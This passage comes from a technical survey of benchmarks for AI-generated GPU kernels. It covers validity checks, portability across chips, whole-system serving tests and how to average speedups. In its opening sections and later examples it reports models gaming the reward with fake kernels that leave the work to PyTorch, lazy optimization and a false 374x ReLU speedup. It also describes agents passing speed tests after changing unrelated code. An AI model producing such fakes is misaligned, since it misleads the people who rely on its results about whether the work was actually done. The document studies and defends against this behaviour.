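Other fake kernels can still get past simple rules. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types from its own training runs. In some, the program never called its kernel or ignored the result. In others, the kernel passed the data through unchanged while PyTorch did the computation. These programs return correct outputs and run at about PyTorch's speed, so they inflate the share of solved tasks more than the speedup.

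*TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to write Triton kernels. A program that fails a validity check scores 0 for both correctness and speed. A rule-based tool checks that the program calls a real Triton kernel and doesn't rely on PyTorch, and a language model judges whether the kernel does the required work. The speed reward is capped at 2.

The model writes a plan before the code. Training rewards the plan only for speed and the code only for correctness, so it doesn't penalize correct code for following a slow plan. On Level 1 of KernelBench, the model trained this way solved 78% of tasks, against 65% to 75% for six versions trained with one combined reward for the whole answer. Its fast_1 was 36%, against 29% to 35% for the others. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the gain in speed may be due to chance.

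The table shows the share of tasks solved in ten attempts, first under the ordinary test and then with the validity check. AutoTriton is an earlier model of the same size. Its training rewarded correctness but had a weaker check for fake kernels.

| Model | Level 1, ordinary | Level 1, with check | Level 2, ordinary | Level 2, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TritonRL | 81% | 78% | 77% | 23% |
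| AutoTriton | 87% | 57% | 94% | 1% |
| Claude 3.7 | 73% | 63% | 65% | 14% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74% | 69% | 79% | 14% |

On Level 1, TritonRL's check hardly affects TritonRL itself but removes about a third of AutoTriton's successes. On Level 2, it removes most successes for every model in the table, including TritonRL. Not all of the rejected programs were cheating, because KernelBench lets a model leave operations to PyTorch, while the check rejects programs that leave the main operations to PyTorch. A second version of TritonRL, which first learned from a different teacher model, had its Level 2 success rate fall only from 30% to 23%.

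The language model that judges validity can also make mistakes. Woo and colleagues compared its judgments with those of Claude Opus 4.5 and report that it wrongly accepted 2% and wrongly rejected 2%. Its error rates against human experts were below 10%, but that comparison covered only 22 kernels.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, consider such judges too imprecise and instead check which kernels run. Their harness records every Triton kernel that the program launches and runs the program in both training and evaluation mode, since some programs skipped the work in one of them. If no Triton kernel runs in either mode, the program counts as incorrect. By this test, about 10% of AutoTriton's Level 1 programs were fake. This definition is narrower than Woo and colleagues', because a program with a trivial kernel would pass.

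A correct program scores 1 plus its speedup, and the harness counts any speedup above 3x as 3x. A false 374x speedup would therefore score 4 instead of 375. A real 1.5x speedup scores only 2.5, so the limit reduces the harm from a false speedup but can't replace the check.

Even with the check, the model could score through what Liu and colleagues call lazy optimization, in which it writes a real kernel for a minor operation, such as a sum, and leaves the slow operations to PyTorch. The share of Level 2 tasks with any speedup kept rising during training, but the share with a speedup of at least 1.2x stopped rising after about 100 training steps. AutoTriton shows the same pattern. On Level 2, 30.6% of its programs were faster than PyTorch, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast.

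Liu and colleagues therefore added rewards based on a profile of the program's runtime, to favour kernels that speed up the real bottlenecks. They also used the profile to decide which attempts to train on. On Level 2, 31.6% of the final 14-billion-parameter model's kernels reached a speedup of at least 1.2x, compared with 28.6% for GPT-5 and 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Keeping the best kernel from several rounds of revision raised the model's share to 47.8%.

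## Does a speedup hold on other hardware and in whole systems?

Even a valid, carefully timed speedup is measured on one chip and at one input size. On another chip, the runtimes of the baseline and the new program rarely change by the same factor, so the speedup is usually different. In a larger system, the kernel may account for only a small part of the total runtime, so making it faster may save little time overall.

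### Why the best program depends on the chip

The roofline model's threshold between memory-bound and compute-bound kernels differs from chip to chip. For BF16, it is about 153 operations per byte on NVIDIA's A100 and about 296 on the newer H100. A kernel that does 200 operations per byte is therefore compute-bound on the A100 and memory-bound on the H100. Rewriting it to move fewer bytes would not speed it up on the A100 but could make it up to 1.48x faster on the H100.

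Cache size matters in a similar way. When PyTorch runs two operations in a row on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in FP32, the intermediate result takes 67 megabytes. That is too large for the A100's 40-megabyte cache but fits in the B200's 128-megabyte cache. Fusing the two operations may therefore help less on the B200, where the intermediate result might stay in cache even without fusion.

Chips also differ in their special instructions. In *MultiKernelBench*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe two alternatives to NVIDIA's GPUs. Google's TPU connects thousands of multiply-and-add units in a grid, so it can multiply matrices without accessing memory along the way, but it is less suited to element-by-element operations. Huawei's NPU has separate units for control, vectors and matrices, and a fast program keeps all three busy at once. Programs can need rewriting even for a new generation of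 the same brand's chips. Ouyang and colleagues note that experts took two years after the release of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs to adapt FlashAttention to them.

### The same kernels on two GPUs

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well kernels carry over between NVIDIA cards. DeepSeek R1 had written one kernel for each KernelBench task from a prompt with no information about the GPU. On Level 2, 36% of these kernels were correct and faster than eager PyTorch on an L40S, compared with 47% on an A10G. So at least 11 of the 100 Level 2 kernels beat PyTorch on the A10G but not on the L40S.

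Results on Level 1 were more stable, with kernels that beat PyTorch on the L40S showing similar speedups on the other GPUs. Level 2 results probably varied more partly because each task combines different kinds of operations, such as a convolution and some lighter steps, and the share of time each operation takes depends on the GPU. The fast_1 score also exaggerates small changes, because a kernel that goes from 0.98x to 1.02x counts as a new success.

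A model could write a separate kernel for each GPU instead. Ouyang and colleagues saw more hardware-specific optimizations when the prompt included the chip's specifications and examples of useful techniques. But they also report that models made more errors when attempting complex optimizations or using specialised instructions, such as those for Tensor Cores.

### Chips from other makers

MultiKernelBench extends KernelBench to 285 tasks and runs them on an NVIDIA L20, a Huawei Ascend 910B2 and a Google TPU v2-8. The models write a new kernel for each chip, in CUDA for the L20, AscendC for the 910B2 and Pallas for the TPU. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can program each chip, not whether a kernel written for one chip performs well on another.

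Each cell shows the share of tasks solved in one attempt, followed by the share on which the kernel also beat eager PyTorch:

| Model | NVIDIA | Huawei | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 52.6% / 26.0% | 1.4% / 0.0% | 2.8% / 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.0% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 0.4% | 8.4% / 7.7% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 44.2% / 19.3% | 0.7% / 0.0% | 7.4% / 7.0% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% / 5.3% | 1.8% / 0.4% | 6.3% / 2.8% |
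| DeepSeek V3 | 21.4% / 6.3% | 2.5% / 1.1% | 4.6% / 4.2% |

Most of the Huawei kernels didn't compile. In about three quarters of the failed compilations, the error was a missing function or other member, such as a call to a ready-made softmax that AscendC doesn't have. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of AscendC code in the models' training data.

A second experiment supports that explanation. The standard prompt contains one example, an addition. When Wen and colleagues replaced it with an example of the same type as the task, GPT-4o's success rate on matrix multiplication for the Huawei chip rose from 0% to 35%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0% to 24%. The new example helped the models write valid code, but none of these kernels was faster than PyTorch.

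In the Google results, over 90% of Claude Sonnet 4's correct TPU kernels beat PyTorch, compared with 43% of its correct NVIDIA kernels. Claude solved few tasks on the TPU, mostly simple ones such as activation functions, so the higher rate probably doesn't mean that it is better at optimizing for that chip. The PyTorch baseline may also have been weaker on the TPU.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. Using the same language on every platform doesn't remove the problem. *KernelGenBench* (2026) tests 110 operations on six hardware platforms, all in Triton, and reports that tasks "can transfer poorly across platforms". Two of the platforms are anonymous for commercial reasons, so those results are hard for outsiders to check.

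### The same chip in BF16

A chip's turning point also depends on the number format, so changing the format can alter a speedup much as changing the chip does. Zhang and colleagues repeated their KernelBench-Verified test in BF16 on the same type of GPU, an H200. They asked the models for kernels optimized for BF16, converted the inputs and the PyTorch code to that format, and applied their looser BF16 tolerance.

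On Level 2, every model's average speedup rose:

| Model | Speedup, FP32 task with TF32 baseline | Speedup, BF16 | Solved, FP32 | Solved, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85x | 1.63x | 99% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.73x | 1.24x | 97% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.65x | 1.19x | 99% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.62x | 1.10x | 97% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.57x | 1.08x | 95% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.62x | 0.98x | 96% | 75% |
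| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.60x | 0.81x | 95% | 61% |

The averages cover only solved tasks, and the models solved fewer tasks in BF16. This can't explain much of GPT-5.5's rise. It solved 14 fewer tasks, and if its speedups on the others had stayed the same, those 14 would have had to average about 0.02x in the first test to produce the rise. Its speedups on 21 tasks also went from below 1x to above 1x. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average is much less reliable because it covers only 37 of the 97 tasks.

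Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to faster arithmetic with unchanged memory bandwidth. Tensor Cores multiply BF16 numbers twice as fast as TF32 numbers, so memory traffic should take up a larger share of the runtime, which makes fusion more valuable.

However, a BF16 number also takes up half as many bytes as an FP32 number. The time spent moving data therefore halves along with the time spent on arithmetic, and fusion should help by about the same factor as before. Only fixed overheads, such as kernel launches, take up a larger share of the runtime.

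The multiplication itself is probably a better explanation. Zhang and colleagues say they substituted a new baseline timing in the first test, so a program that left TF32 off would have been compared with a baseline that used it. Running in BF16 removes this handicap. If this explanation is right, 1.63x measures GPT-5.5's gain from fusion better than 0.85x does.

BF16 didn't help most models on Level 1, where fewer tasks contain a large matrix product. GPT-5.5 stayed at 0.90x, five models scored lower than before, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved. On Level 3, GPT-5.5 rose from 0.92x to 1.12x.

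### Problem 94

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their explanation with Level 2 problem 94, the matrix multiplication followed by four lighter operations. GPT-5.5's program, which fuses the lighter operations, scored 0.21x in the first test and 1.70x in BF16.

Neither score fits their own time estimates, which limit the gain from fusion to 1.19x in TF32 and 1.38x in BF16.

The TF32 baseline took an estimated 0.95 milliseconds, including 0.8 for the multiplication. At 0.21x, the new program would have taken 0.95 / 0.21 = 4.5 milliseconds. If the multiplication still took 0.8, the fused kernel must have taken 3.7 milliseconds, about 25 times as long as the four kernels it replaced. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fused kernel used the GPU's processors less fully, but that is unlikely to explain a factor of 25. The program's overall slowdown would be easier to explain if the multiplication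 ran without Tensor Cores.

In BF16, the estimated baseline is 0.55 milliseconds, so with a 1.70x speedup the program would have taken 0.55 / 1.70 = 0.32 milliseconds. That is less than the 0.4 milliseconds estimated for the multiplication alone, which both programs pass to cuBLAS.

Zhang and colleagues' estimate of memory traffic also doesn't match their timings. They calculate that fusion saves 2 megabytes of reads and writes, which would take about 0.4 microseconds at their bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. That is less than 1/300 of the 0.15 milliseconds they assign to the lighter operations, so either the matrix sizes or the times must be wrong. Their peak rate for BF16 looks too high as well, since it is four times the rate KernelBench v0.1 uses for the closely related H100.

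The measured speedups may still be correct, but they don't show that the same optimization fails in TF32 and succeeds in BF16. To test that, someone would have to turn on TF32 in GPT-5.5's FP32 program and time it again.

### Small inputs and large ones

A speedup can also disappear when the input grows. Wen and colleagues found that models often beat PyTorch on activation functions that run for only about 2 microseconds. They suspect these gains come from measurement noise or lower overhead, since the functions do so little calculation.

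The made-up example below compares two ways to speed up a program that has a fixed overhead of 10 microseconds per call. The first cuts the overhead to 4 microseconds and leaves the data processing unchanged. The second keeps the overhead but processes the data twice as fast.

| Baseline's time on the data (microseconds) | Lower fixed cost | Faster processing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00x | 1.09x |
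| 20 | 1.25x | 1.50x |
| 200 | 1.03x | 1.91x |
| 2,000 | 1.00x | 1.99x |

Timing both programs at several input sizes would show that the first is faster on small inputs and the second on large ones. A test at only one size would not show this.

Reducing fixed overhead still helps if the real application makes many small calls. However, software that serves language models often replays recorded sequences of kernel launches as CUDA graphs, which already removes much of the launch overhead. A kernel that is faster only because it launches faster may then bring no gain. Input sizes in such software also vary with the number of users, so a kernel that is fast for one request may be slow for a hundred.

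### From one kernel to a whole system

Amdahl's law converts a kernel's speedup into a speedup for the whole system, if we know what share of the runtime the kernel used to take:

| Kernel's share of runtime | Kernel 1.2x as fast | Kernel 2x as fast | Kernel 8.5x as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.00x | 1.01x | 1.02x |
| 10% | 1.02x | 1.05x | 1.10x |
| 40% | 1.07x | 1.25x | 1.55x |

The last column uses GPT-5.5's speedup on GELU. If GELU takes 2% of a model's runtime, that speedup makes the whole model about 2% faster. A 1.2x speedup on an operation that takes 40% of the runtime would make the model about 7% faster.

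KernelBench scores don't include each kernel's share of a system's runtime, so they can't be used to predict the speedup of the whole system. That speedup has to be measured by running the system with the new kernel in it.

### Kernels in serving software

*RealisticTritonBench* does this with 31 tasks from PyTorch and from vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving language models. Each task comes from a change to a Triton kernel that the project's developers reviewed and accepted. The model has to speed up an existing kernel in 13 tasks, fix a bug or add a feature in 7, and write a new kernel in 11. It works as an agent that can search the project's code.

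The benchmark inserts the model's kernel into the software and runs three kinds of test:

- The project's unit tests check the kernel's output.
- A standard set of questions shows whether the language model being served still answers as accurately.
- A separate program sends requests and measures the time until the first token arrives and the time for each further token.

The baseline is the developers' accepted kernel. A speedup of 1x therefore means the model's code is as fast as an expert's, and a score below 1x can still improve on the old code. To succeed, a kernel must pass the tests that the developers' kernel passes, preserve accuracy and reach at least 0.98x on both times.

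On average, the five model configurations succeeded on 19% of the tasks. Qwen3.5 did best, with 8 of 31. The models solved 31% of the fixes and extensions and 23% of the optimization tasks, but only 5% of the tasks that required a new kernel.

Among kernels that passed all unit tests, the average speedup was 1.06x for the first token and 0.96x for each later token. The 1.06x depends on GPT-5.4, which averaged 1.38x over only 11 tasks. The other four models averaged 0.98x. In one case, the developers' kernel performed a set of calculations only when the user asked for them, while the model's kernel always performed them.

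The test may be too lenient on speed for some tasks. By Amdahl's law, a kernel that takes 2% of the runtime could become half as fast and still leave the whole system running at 0.98x its original speed. The experiments also ran on consumer RTX 3090 graphics cards. Developers probably tuned many of their kernels for data-centre GPUs, so the comparison with experts might come out differently on those GPUs.

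Accuracy was the bigger obstacle, as only 48% of the kernels that passed all unit tests also preserved the language model's accuracy. One kernel that failed, written for a mixture-of-experts layer, split a long sum among parallel threads, added the parts in whatever order they finished, and rounded the results differently from the developers' version. The differences in each call were tiny, but they built up over dozens of layers and thousands of tokens and lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

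*RealisticTritonBench* argues that no error tolerance for a single kernel can decide such cases, because the acceptable error depends on the model and how people use it. That is a good reason to test the whole system, but small rounding differences can also change a few answers for better or worse. If the benchmark counts any drop as a failure, a harmless kernel could fail nearly half the time by chance, so the 48% may understate how many kernels were safe to use.

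### What ISO-Bench found

*ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tests a broader skill on the same two serving programs. Each of its 54 tasks, 39 from vLLM and 15 from SGLang, describes a bottleneck and gives an agent up to two hours to change any part of the code. The benchmark runs the changed code on one H100 and compares the result with the developers' own improvement.

An agent passes the speed test if its version is at most 5% slower than the developers'. A language model then judges whether the agent changed the right part of the code. Nangia and colleagues count a result as a true success only if it meets both conditions:

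| Agent program | Model | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 27% |
| TRAE | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28% | 80% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5 | 21% | 80% |
| TRAE | GPT-5 | 18% | 87% |

The ranking almost reverses between the two projects. The agent program around a model also matters a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 80% of the SGLang tasks when run in TRAE but only 27% in Claude Code. There are only 15 SGLang tasks, so each is worth almost 7 percentage points, but the gap is eight tasks.

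Finding the bottleneck was rarely the main difficulty. On vLLM, TRAE with GPT-5 changed the right code in 34 of 39 tasks but matched the developers' speed in only 7 of those. But the task description already points to the bottleneck, so the results are weak evidence of how well agents would find one on their own.

A change can speed up a whole system without making any GPU calculation faster. In one vLLM task, TRAE with Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved some reshaping steps out of an attention operation, as the developers had done. This saved time on the CPU and raised throughput by 21%. A benchmark of isolated kernels would not measure such a gain.

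The judge matters because some agents passed the speed test after changing unrelated code. Claude Code did so on 3 of the 15 SGLang tasks. The 5% margin makes this easier, since unchanged code would also pass if the developers' change made the program only 4% faster.

In another case, TRAE with Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the speed of the developers' code on the language model Bamba-9B, but Bamba-9B's accuracy fell from 32% to 0%. The agent had hard-coded tensor sizes, and the model produced garbage. All the true successes kept their accuracy within the allowed range. The judge's reliability is less certain because Nangia and colleagues did not compare its verdicts with those of human experts.

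The tasks also exclude changes to ten or more files, so they leave out most redesigns of a whole system. Because the developers' changes are public, the models may have been trained on the solutions.

### Tuning or writing the whole server

*InferenceBench* gives an agent a language model, one H100 and two hours to set up a fast server for the model by any method. Across 15 combinations of agent and model, the best server was 8.08x as fast as a simple PyTorch server. vLLM with its default settings reached 4.05x, so most of an 8x gain can come from installing existing software and choosing better settings. A simple automatic search over settings reached up to 11.53x within the same time limit, more than any agent.

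Kamahori, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let AI Agents Write Your Serving Stack with VibeServe*, go further and have agents write a complete server for one model, chip and type of request. With Llama 3.1 8B on an H100, a combination that engineers have tuned heavily, the generated server only matched vLLM and SGLang. On less common set-ups, the generated servers were 1.69 to 6.27 times as fast as existing software. These gains come from six case studies that the system's developers chose, so they don't show how often an unusual set-up would benefit. They fit the pattern on single kernels, where models produce the largest speedups when specialists haven't already tuned the baseline.

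## How should many speedups be combined into one score?

A benchmark with 100 tasks produces 100 speedups, and a leaderboard has room for one number. Papers usually report a mean, but there are three common kinds, and they can disagree enormously. Suppose a model leaves three programs exactly as fast as before and makes a fourth 100 times as fast:

| Mean | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | (1 + 1 + 1 + 100) / 4 | 25.75x |
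| Geometric | (1 × 1 × 1 × 100)^(1/4) | 3.16x |
| Harmonic | 4 / (1/1 + 1/1 + 1/1 + 1/100) | 1.33x |

The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are equal only if all the speedups are the same. Otherwise the arithmetic mean is the highest and the harmonic mean the lowest, and the gap widens as the speedups spread out. GPT-5.4's AlgoTune results in SEDIMA have a harmonic mean of 1.56x and an arithmetic mean of 4.9x.

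### What each mean assumes about runtimes

Someone who runs all four programs will care how much sooner the whole batch finishes:

total speedup = sum of baseline runtimes / sum of new runtimes

This depends on how long each program takes, which the speedups alone don't reveal.

If all four programs used to take 100 seconds, the batch took 400 seconds before and takes 100 + 100 + 100 + 1 = 301 seconds now. The total speedup is 1.33x, the harmonic mean. The same holds for any set of speedups. A program with baseline runtime B and speedup s now takes B/s, so n programs with the same B have a total speedup of

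nB / (B/s₁ + … + B/sₙ) = n / (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ)

Now suppose that all four programs take 1 second after the change. Their baseline runtimes must have been 1, 1, 1 and 100 seconds, so the batch went from 103 seconds to 4. That is 25.75x, the arithmetic mean. In general, each baseline runtime is s times the new runtime T, and if T is the same for all programs, it cancels:

(s₁T + … + sₙT) / nT = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n

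Using the arithmetic mean therefore amounts to assuming that the program with the 100x gain used to take 100 times as long as each of the others. This assumption favors the model, because a model's largest gains are rarely on the slowest programs.

John, in *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance*, gives one set of five speedups (2x, 1x, 4x, 0.8x and 1.25x) with three different sets of runtimes:

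| Baseline runtimes (seconds) | New runtimes (seconds) | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 500, 50, 200, 1,000, 250 | 250, 50, 50, 1,250, 200 | 1.11x |
| 100 each | 50, 100, 25, 125, 80 | 1.32x |
| 200, 100, 400, 80, 125 | 100 each | 1.81x |

The second row matches the harmonic mean, and the third matches the arithmetic mean. In the first row, the longest program became slower, so the batch's overall speedup is lower than either mean. The geometric mean of the five speedups is 1.52x, which matches none of the rows.

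If the runtimes are known, weights give the right answer for any batch. With w as each program's share of the total baseline runtime,

total speedup = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + … + wₙ/sₙ)

In *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, Nematallah (2026) points out that Amdahl's law is the special case with two parts, one of which keeps its old speed. John shows that an arithmetic mean weighted by the new runtimes gives the same result. The unweighted arithmetic mean is correct when a machine will spend equal time on each kind of job and use the faster code to do more work.

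The harmonic mean can also be read as an average saving. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, have AI agents speed up 32 scientific programs on CPUs and score each agent by the average share of the baseline runtime it saves. They show that this score contains the same information as the harmonic mean:

harmonic mean = 1 / (1 − average share of runtime saved)

By this formula, GPT-5.4's 1.56x on AlgoTune means that it saved an average of 36% of a task's runtime.

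### What happens when the baseline changes

The geometric mean has no such reading, but it does have one property that the others lack. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, compares three computers on two programs:

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (seconds) | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2 (seconds) | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total (seconds) | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |

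Any of the three can serve as the baseline. Each cell below gives the mean speedups of computers 1, 2 and 3, in that order:

| Baseline | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer 1 | 1 / 5.05 / 25.0 | 1 / 1 / 1.58 | 1 / 0.20 / 0.10 |
| Computer 2 | 5.05 / 1 / 2.75 | 1 / 1 / 1.58 | 0.20 / 1 / 0.91 |
| Computer 3 | 10.0 / 1.10 / 1 | 0.63 / 0.63 / 1 | 0.04 / 0.36 / 1 |

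The arithmetic mean speedup of computer 2 over computer 1 is five, and so is that of computer 1 over computer 2. Whichever computer is the baseline appears slowest under the arithmetic mean and fastest under the harmonic mean.

The geometric mean ranks computer 3 first every time, ahead of the other two by a factor of 1.58. *Guidelines for Experimental Algorithmics in Network Analysis* (2019) recommends it for this consistency. The geometric mean of the speedups equals the ratio of the two programs' geometric mean runtimes. If two models share a baseline, its runtimes therefore cancel when we divide one score by the other, so the choice of baseline cannot change their order.

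However, the 1.58 isn't a ratio of total running times. Computer 3 finishes the pair of programs 25 times as fast as computer 1. The geometric mean also rates computers 1 and 2 as equal, although computer 2 finishes the pair nine times as fast. The textbook supplement *Choosing the Right Mean* explains that those two would tie only in a workload that ran the first program 100 times as often as the second. For three or more computers, generally no single workload gives total times proportional to all the geometric means.

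### A dispute since 1986

Computer architects have argued over these properties for four decades. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned that arithmetic means of normalized results (results divided by those of a chosen machine) lead to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean instead.

Smith objected that the time a computer needs for a fixed amount of work is the ultimate measure of its performance, and used one of Fleming and Wallace's own examples. Two programs make up 60% and 40% of a workload, and three processors run them:

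| Processor | Program 1 | Program 2 | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 40 | 28 | 26.4 |
| Y | 10 | 80 | 38 | 23.0 |
| Z | 40 | 20 | 32 | 30.3 |

Y has the longest average runtime but ranks fastest by geometric mean. Smith concedes that the geometric mean gives the same ranking for every baseline, but calls it "consistently wrong". Smith advises adding up the runtimes and then dividing by the baseline's total, which also makes the ranking independent of the baseline.

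John argues that a geometric mean makes sense for quantities that multiply, such as the gains of successive stages in an amplifier, while the runtimes of separate programs add up. *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) rejects the geometric mean on similar grounds, but it also rejects the other two means. It recommends weighting the time saved on each program by that program's importance.

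Ertel (1994), in *On the definition of speedup*, defends the geometric mean by arguing that any average of runtime ratios should satisfy certain axioms and proving that only the geometric mean satisfies them all. But someone who wants to predict a total runtime has no reason to accept those axioms, so they won't be persuaded by the proof.

Eeckhout sided with Smith in 2024 in *R.I.P. geomean speedup*, which recommends a harmonic mean based on equal work or equal time. Nematallah replies that this only makes sense if somebody runs the programs one after another and wants to reduce the total runtime. The programs in a benchmark suite are usually independent, and their runtimes are a poor measure of their importance. In SPEC, a widely used suite for comparing processors, one program takes 503 seconds on a certain server and another takes 113, but the first isn't 4.5 times as important. If halving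 any program's runtime is equally valuable, the geometric mean is the right score.

This applies to code-speedup benchmarks too. When the Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged the input to KernelBench's ReLU task, the task's contribution to a sum of runtimes rose more than 500-fold, even though ReLU had become no more important to users. Smith's method therefore works for a real application with known runtimes, but not for a suite whose designers picked the input sizes.

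That leaves the harmonic and geometric means of speedups, and the choice depends on what the score is for. The harmonic mean estimates how much computing time a model's programs would save if each task originally took an equal share of the total. The geometric mean is better for comparing how well two models optimize, because their ranking doesn't depend on how slow the supplied code was.

*Accelerate Bench* shows that changing the baseline can change which model has the highest harmonic mean. On the benchmark's first version, GPT-6 Astra had the highest harmonic mean, 1.68x, ahead of 1.57x for Tencent's Hy4-Preview. Hy4-Preview had the highest geometric mean, 2.13x. Liu and colleagues then replaced the supplied code on each task with the fastest program that any agent had written. Hy4-Preview now led by harmonic mean, 0.81x to 0.79x. The order of the geometric means stayed the same, because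 a new baseline multiplies every model's geometric mean by the same factor.

Under the new baseline, Kimi K3's harmonic mean fell to 0.21x, while the agent that had previously come last scored 0.39x. Kimi K3 had gained nothing on a task where the best program was 89 times as fast as the supplied code, and that one task accounts for about 59% of the sum in the denominator of its harmonic mean.

### How much one extreme result can do

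In these three made-up cases, a model scores exactly 1x on 99 tasks and something else on the last:

| Speedup on the last task | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 374x | 4.73x | 1.061x | 1.010x |
| 2x | 1.01x | 1.007x | 1.005x |
| 0.01x | 0.99x | 0.955x | 0.503x |

GPT-5.5 got a false 374x speedup on KernelBench by returning a ReLU's input unchanged. That one result would make a model with no real gains look nearly five times as fast as the baseline by the arithmetic mean, but 6% faster by the geometric mean and 1% faster by the harmonic mean.

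A single task can't raise the harmonic mean much. If n speedups start out equal and one of them grows without limit, the harmonic mean rises by a factor of at most n / (n − 1). Nematallah gives the example of ten values, where the rise is at most 11%. The geometric mean has no such limit, but it grows slowly.

Six per cent is still a large error on KernelBench. Under the original test, Zhang and colleagues measured a geometric mean of 1.37x for GPT-5.5 on Level 1. Without the ReLU program, it would have been about 1.29x. The mean fell by 0.20 when they added the hidden tests, and that program accounts for about 0.08 of the drop.

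The harmonic mean, by contrast, is very sensitive to slow programs. In the last row of the table, a single program that takes 100 times as long as the baseline halves the score. AlgoTune mostly avoids this problem because a search can fall back on the supplied program. A suite that counts very slow programs at their measured speed shouldn't use the harmonic mean without a rule for handling them.

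Real gains on a few tasks can also dominate a score. In *Accelerate Bench*, two of the 32 tasks accounted for 22% of all points when Liu and colleagues scored tasks by the share of runtime saved. The same two tasks accounted for 38% when they scored tasks by the logarithm of the speedup, which is what the geometric mean averages.

A mean can also hide a slowdown within a single task. Liu and colleagues give the example of a program with a speedup of 0.75x on one input and 1,000x on another. The harmonic mean is 1.50x, but a user whose inputs resemble the first loses time. Such slowdowns are common when the overall gain is small. Of 342 programs that were faster overall, 102 were slower on at least one input, though only 28 by more than 5%. All 107 programs with a total speedup of at least 2x were faster on every input.

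### Counting successes instead of averaging

KernelBench uses fast_p, the share of tasks with a correct program more than p times as fast as the baseline, instead of any mean of the speedups. Ouyang and colleagues wanted one score that covers both correctness and speed, because some models write a few very fast kernels and others write many correct but slow ones.

Because fast_p doesn't measure how far a speedup exceeds the threshold, it can rank the less useful model higher. On ten tasks, a model that reaches 1.05x on every task would score 100% on fast_1, while a model that reaches 10x on five tasks and 0.9x on the other five would score only 50%, although most users would prefer the second model's programs.

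The choice of threshold can also reverse a ranking. In the newer version of *Accelerate Bench*, GPT-6.1 Terra achieved a speedup of at least 1.25x on 75% of the tasks, compared with 47% for GLM-5.2. But GLM-5.2 reached at least 2x on 38% of the tasks, compared with 25% for GPT-6.1 Terra.

Ouyang and colleagues therefore plot fast_p for a range of thresholds. A complete curve shows the share of tasks at every level of speedup, so it omits only which task had which result.

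### Tasks without a correct program

An incorrect program has no meaningful speedup, so every mean needs a rule for failures. The rule affects what a model gains by attempting a hard task. Suppose that a model reaches 1.2x on nine tasks, and on a tenth it either fails or writes a correct program that runs at 0.2x:

| Rule | Tenth program incorrect | Tenth program correct at 0.2x | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
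| Geometric mean of correct programs only | 1.20x | 1.00x | KernelBench-Verified, CUDA Agent |
| Geometric mean, failures count as 1x | 1.18x | 1.00x | |
| Geometric mean, failures and slowdowns count as 1x | 1.18x | 1.18x | METR, *Accelerate Bench* |
| Arithmetic mean, failures count as 0x | 1.08x | 1.10x | Kevin |
| fast_1 | 90% | 90% | KernelBench |

Under the first two rules, a model scores higher when its program is wrong than when it is correct but slow. Counting failures as 0x fixes this, but it only works with an arithmetic mean. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero and leaves the harmonic mean undefined, since calculating it would require dividing by zero.

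Averaging speedups only over correct programs probably distorts some published comparisons. On Level 1 of KernelBench-Verified, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 each beat PyTorch on 34% of the tasks. Claude had the higher average speedup, 0.53x to Kimi's 0.32x, but Kimi solved 96% of the tasks and Claude 75%. If Kimi's additional correct kernels were slow, they lowered its average, whereas failing those tasks would not have.

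The third rule describes what a sensible user does, which is to time both programs and keep the faster one. For each task, that user gets

max(speedup, 1)

Zhang and colleagues don't apply this rule, so GPT-5.5 can average 0.88x in their test and still beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that the faster kernels averaged 1.5x. For the geometric mean to be 0.88x, the slower ones must have averaged about 0.47x. A user who kept PyTorch for the tasks where the kernel was slower, and for the few failures, would get 1.5^0.53, or about 1.24x.

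Across all seven models combined, most generated kernels are modestly slower than PyTorch, as Zhang and colleagues write, but this is not true of GPT-5.5. About 54% of its correct kernels were faster than PyTorch, so its median correct kernel was faster too. Its slower kernels must also have averaged 0.76x or less, even if the faster ones barely beat PyTorch.

Counting failures as 1x assumes that the user notices them. If a wrong program passes a weak test and is put into use, it can do harm that far outweighs the time it saves. This rule also gives the same score to a failure, a slow program and no attempt, so a benchmark has to report the share of correct programs separately. In *Accelerate Bench*, GPT-6.1 Terra wrote correct programs for all 32 tasks but saved less runtime on average than Kimi K3, which solved 28.

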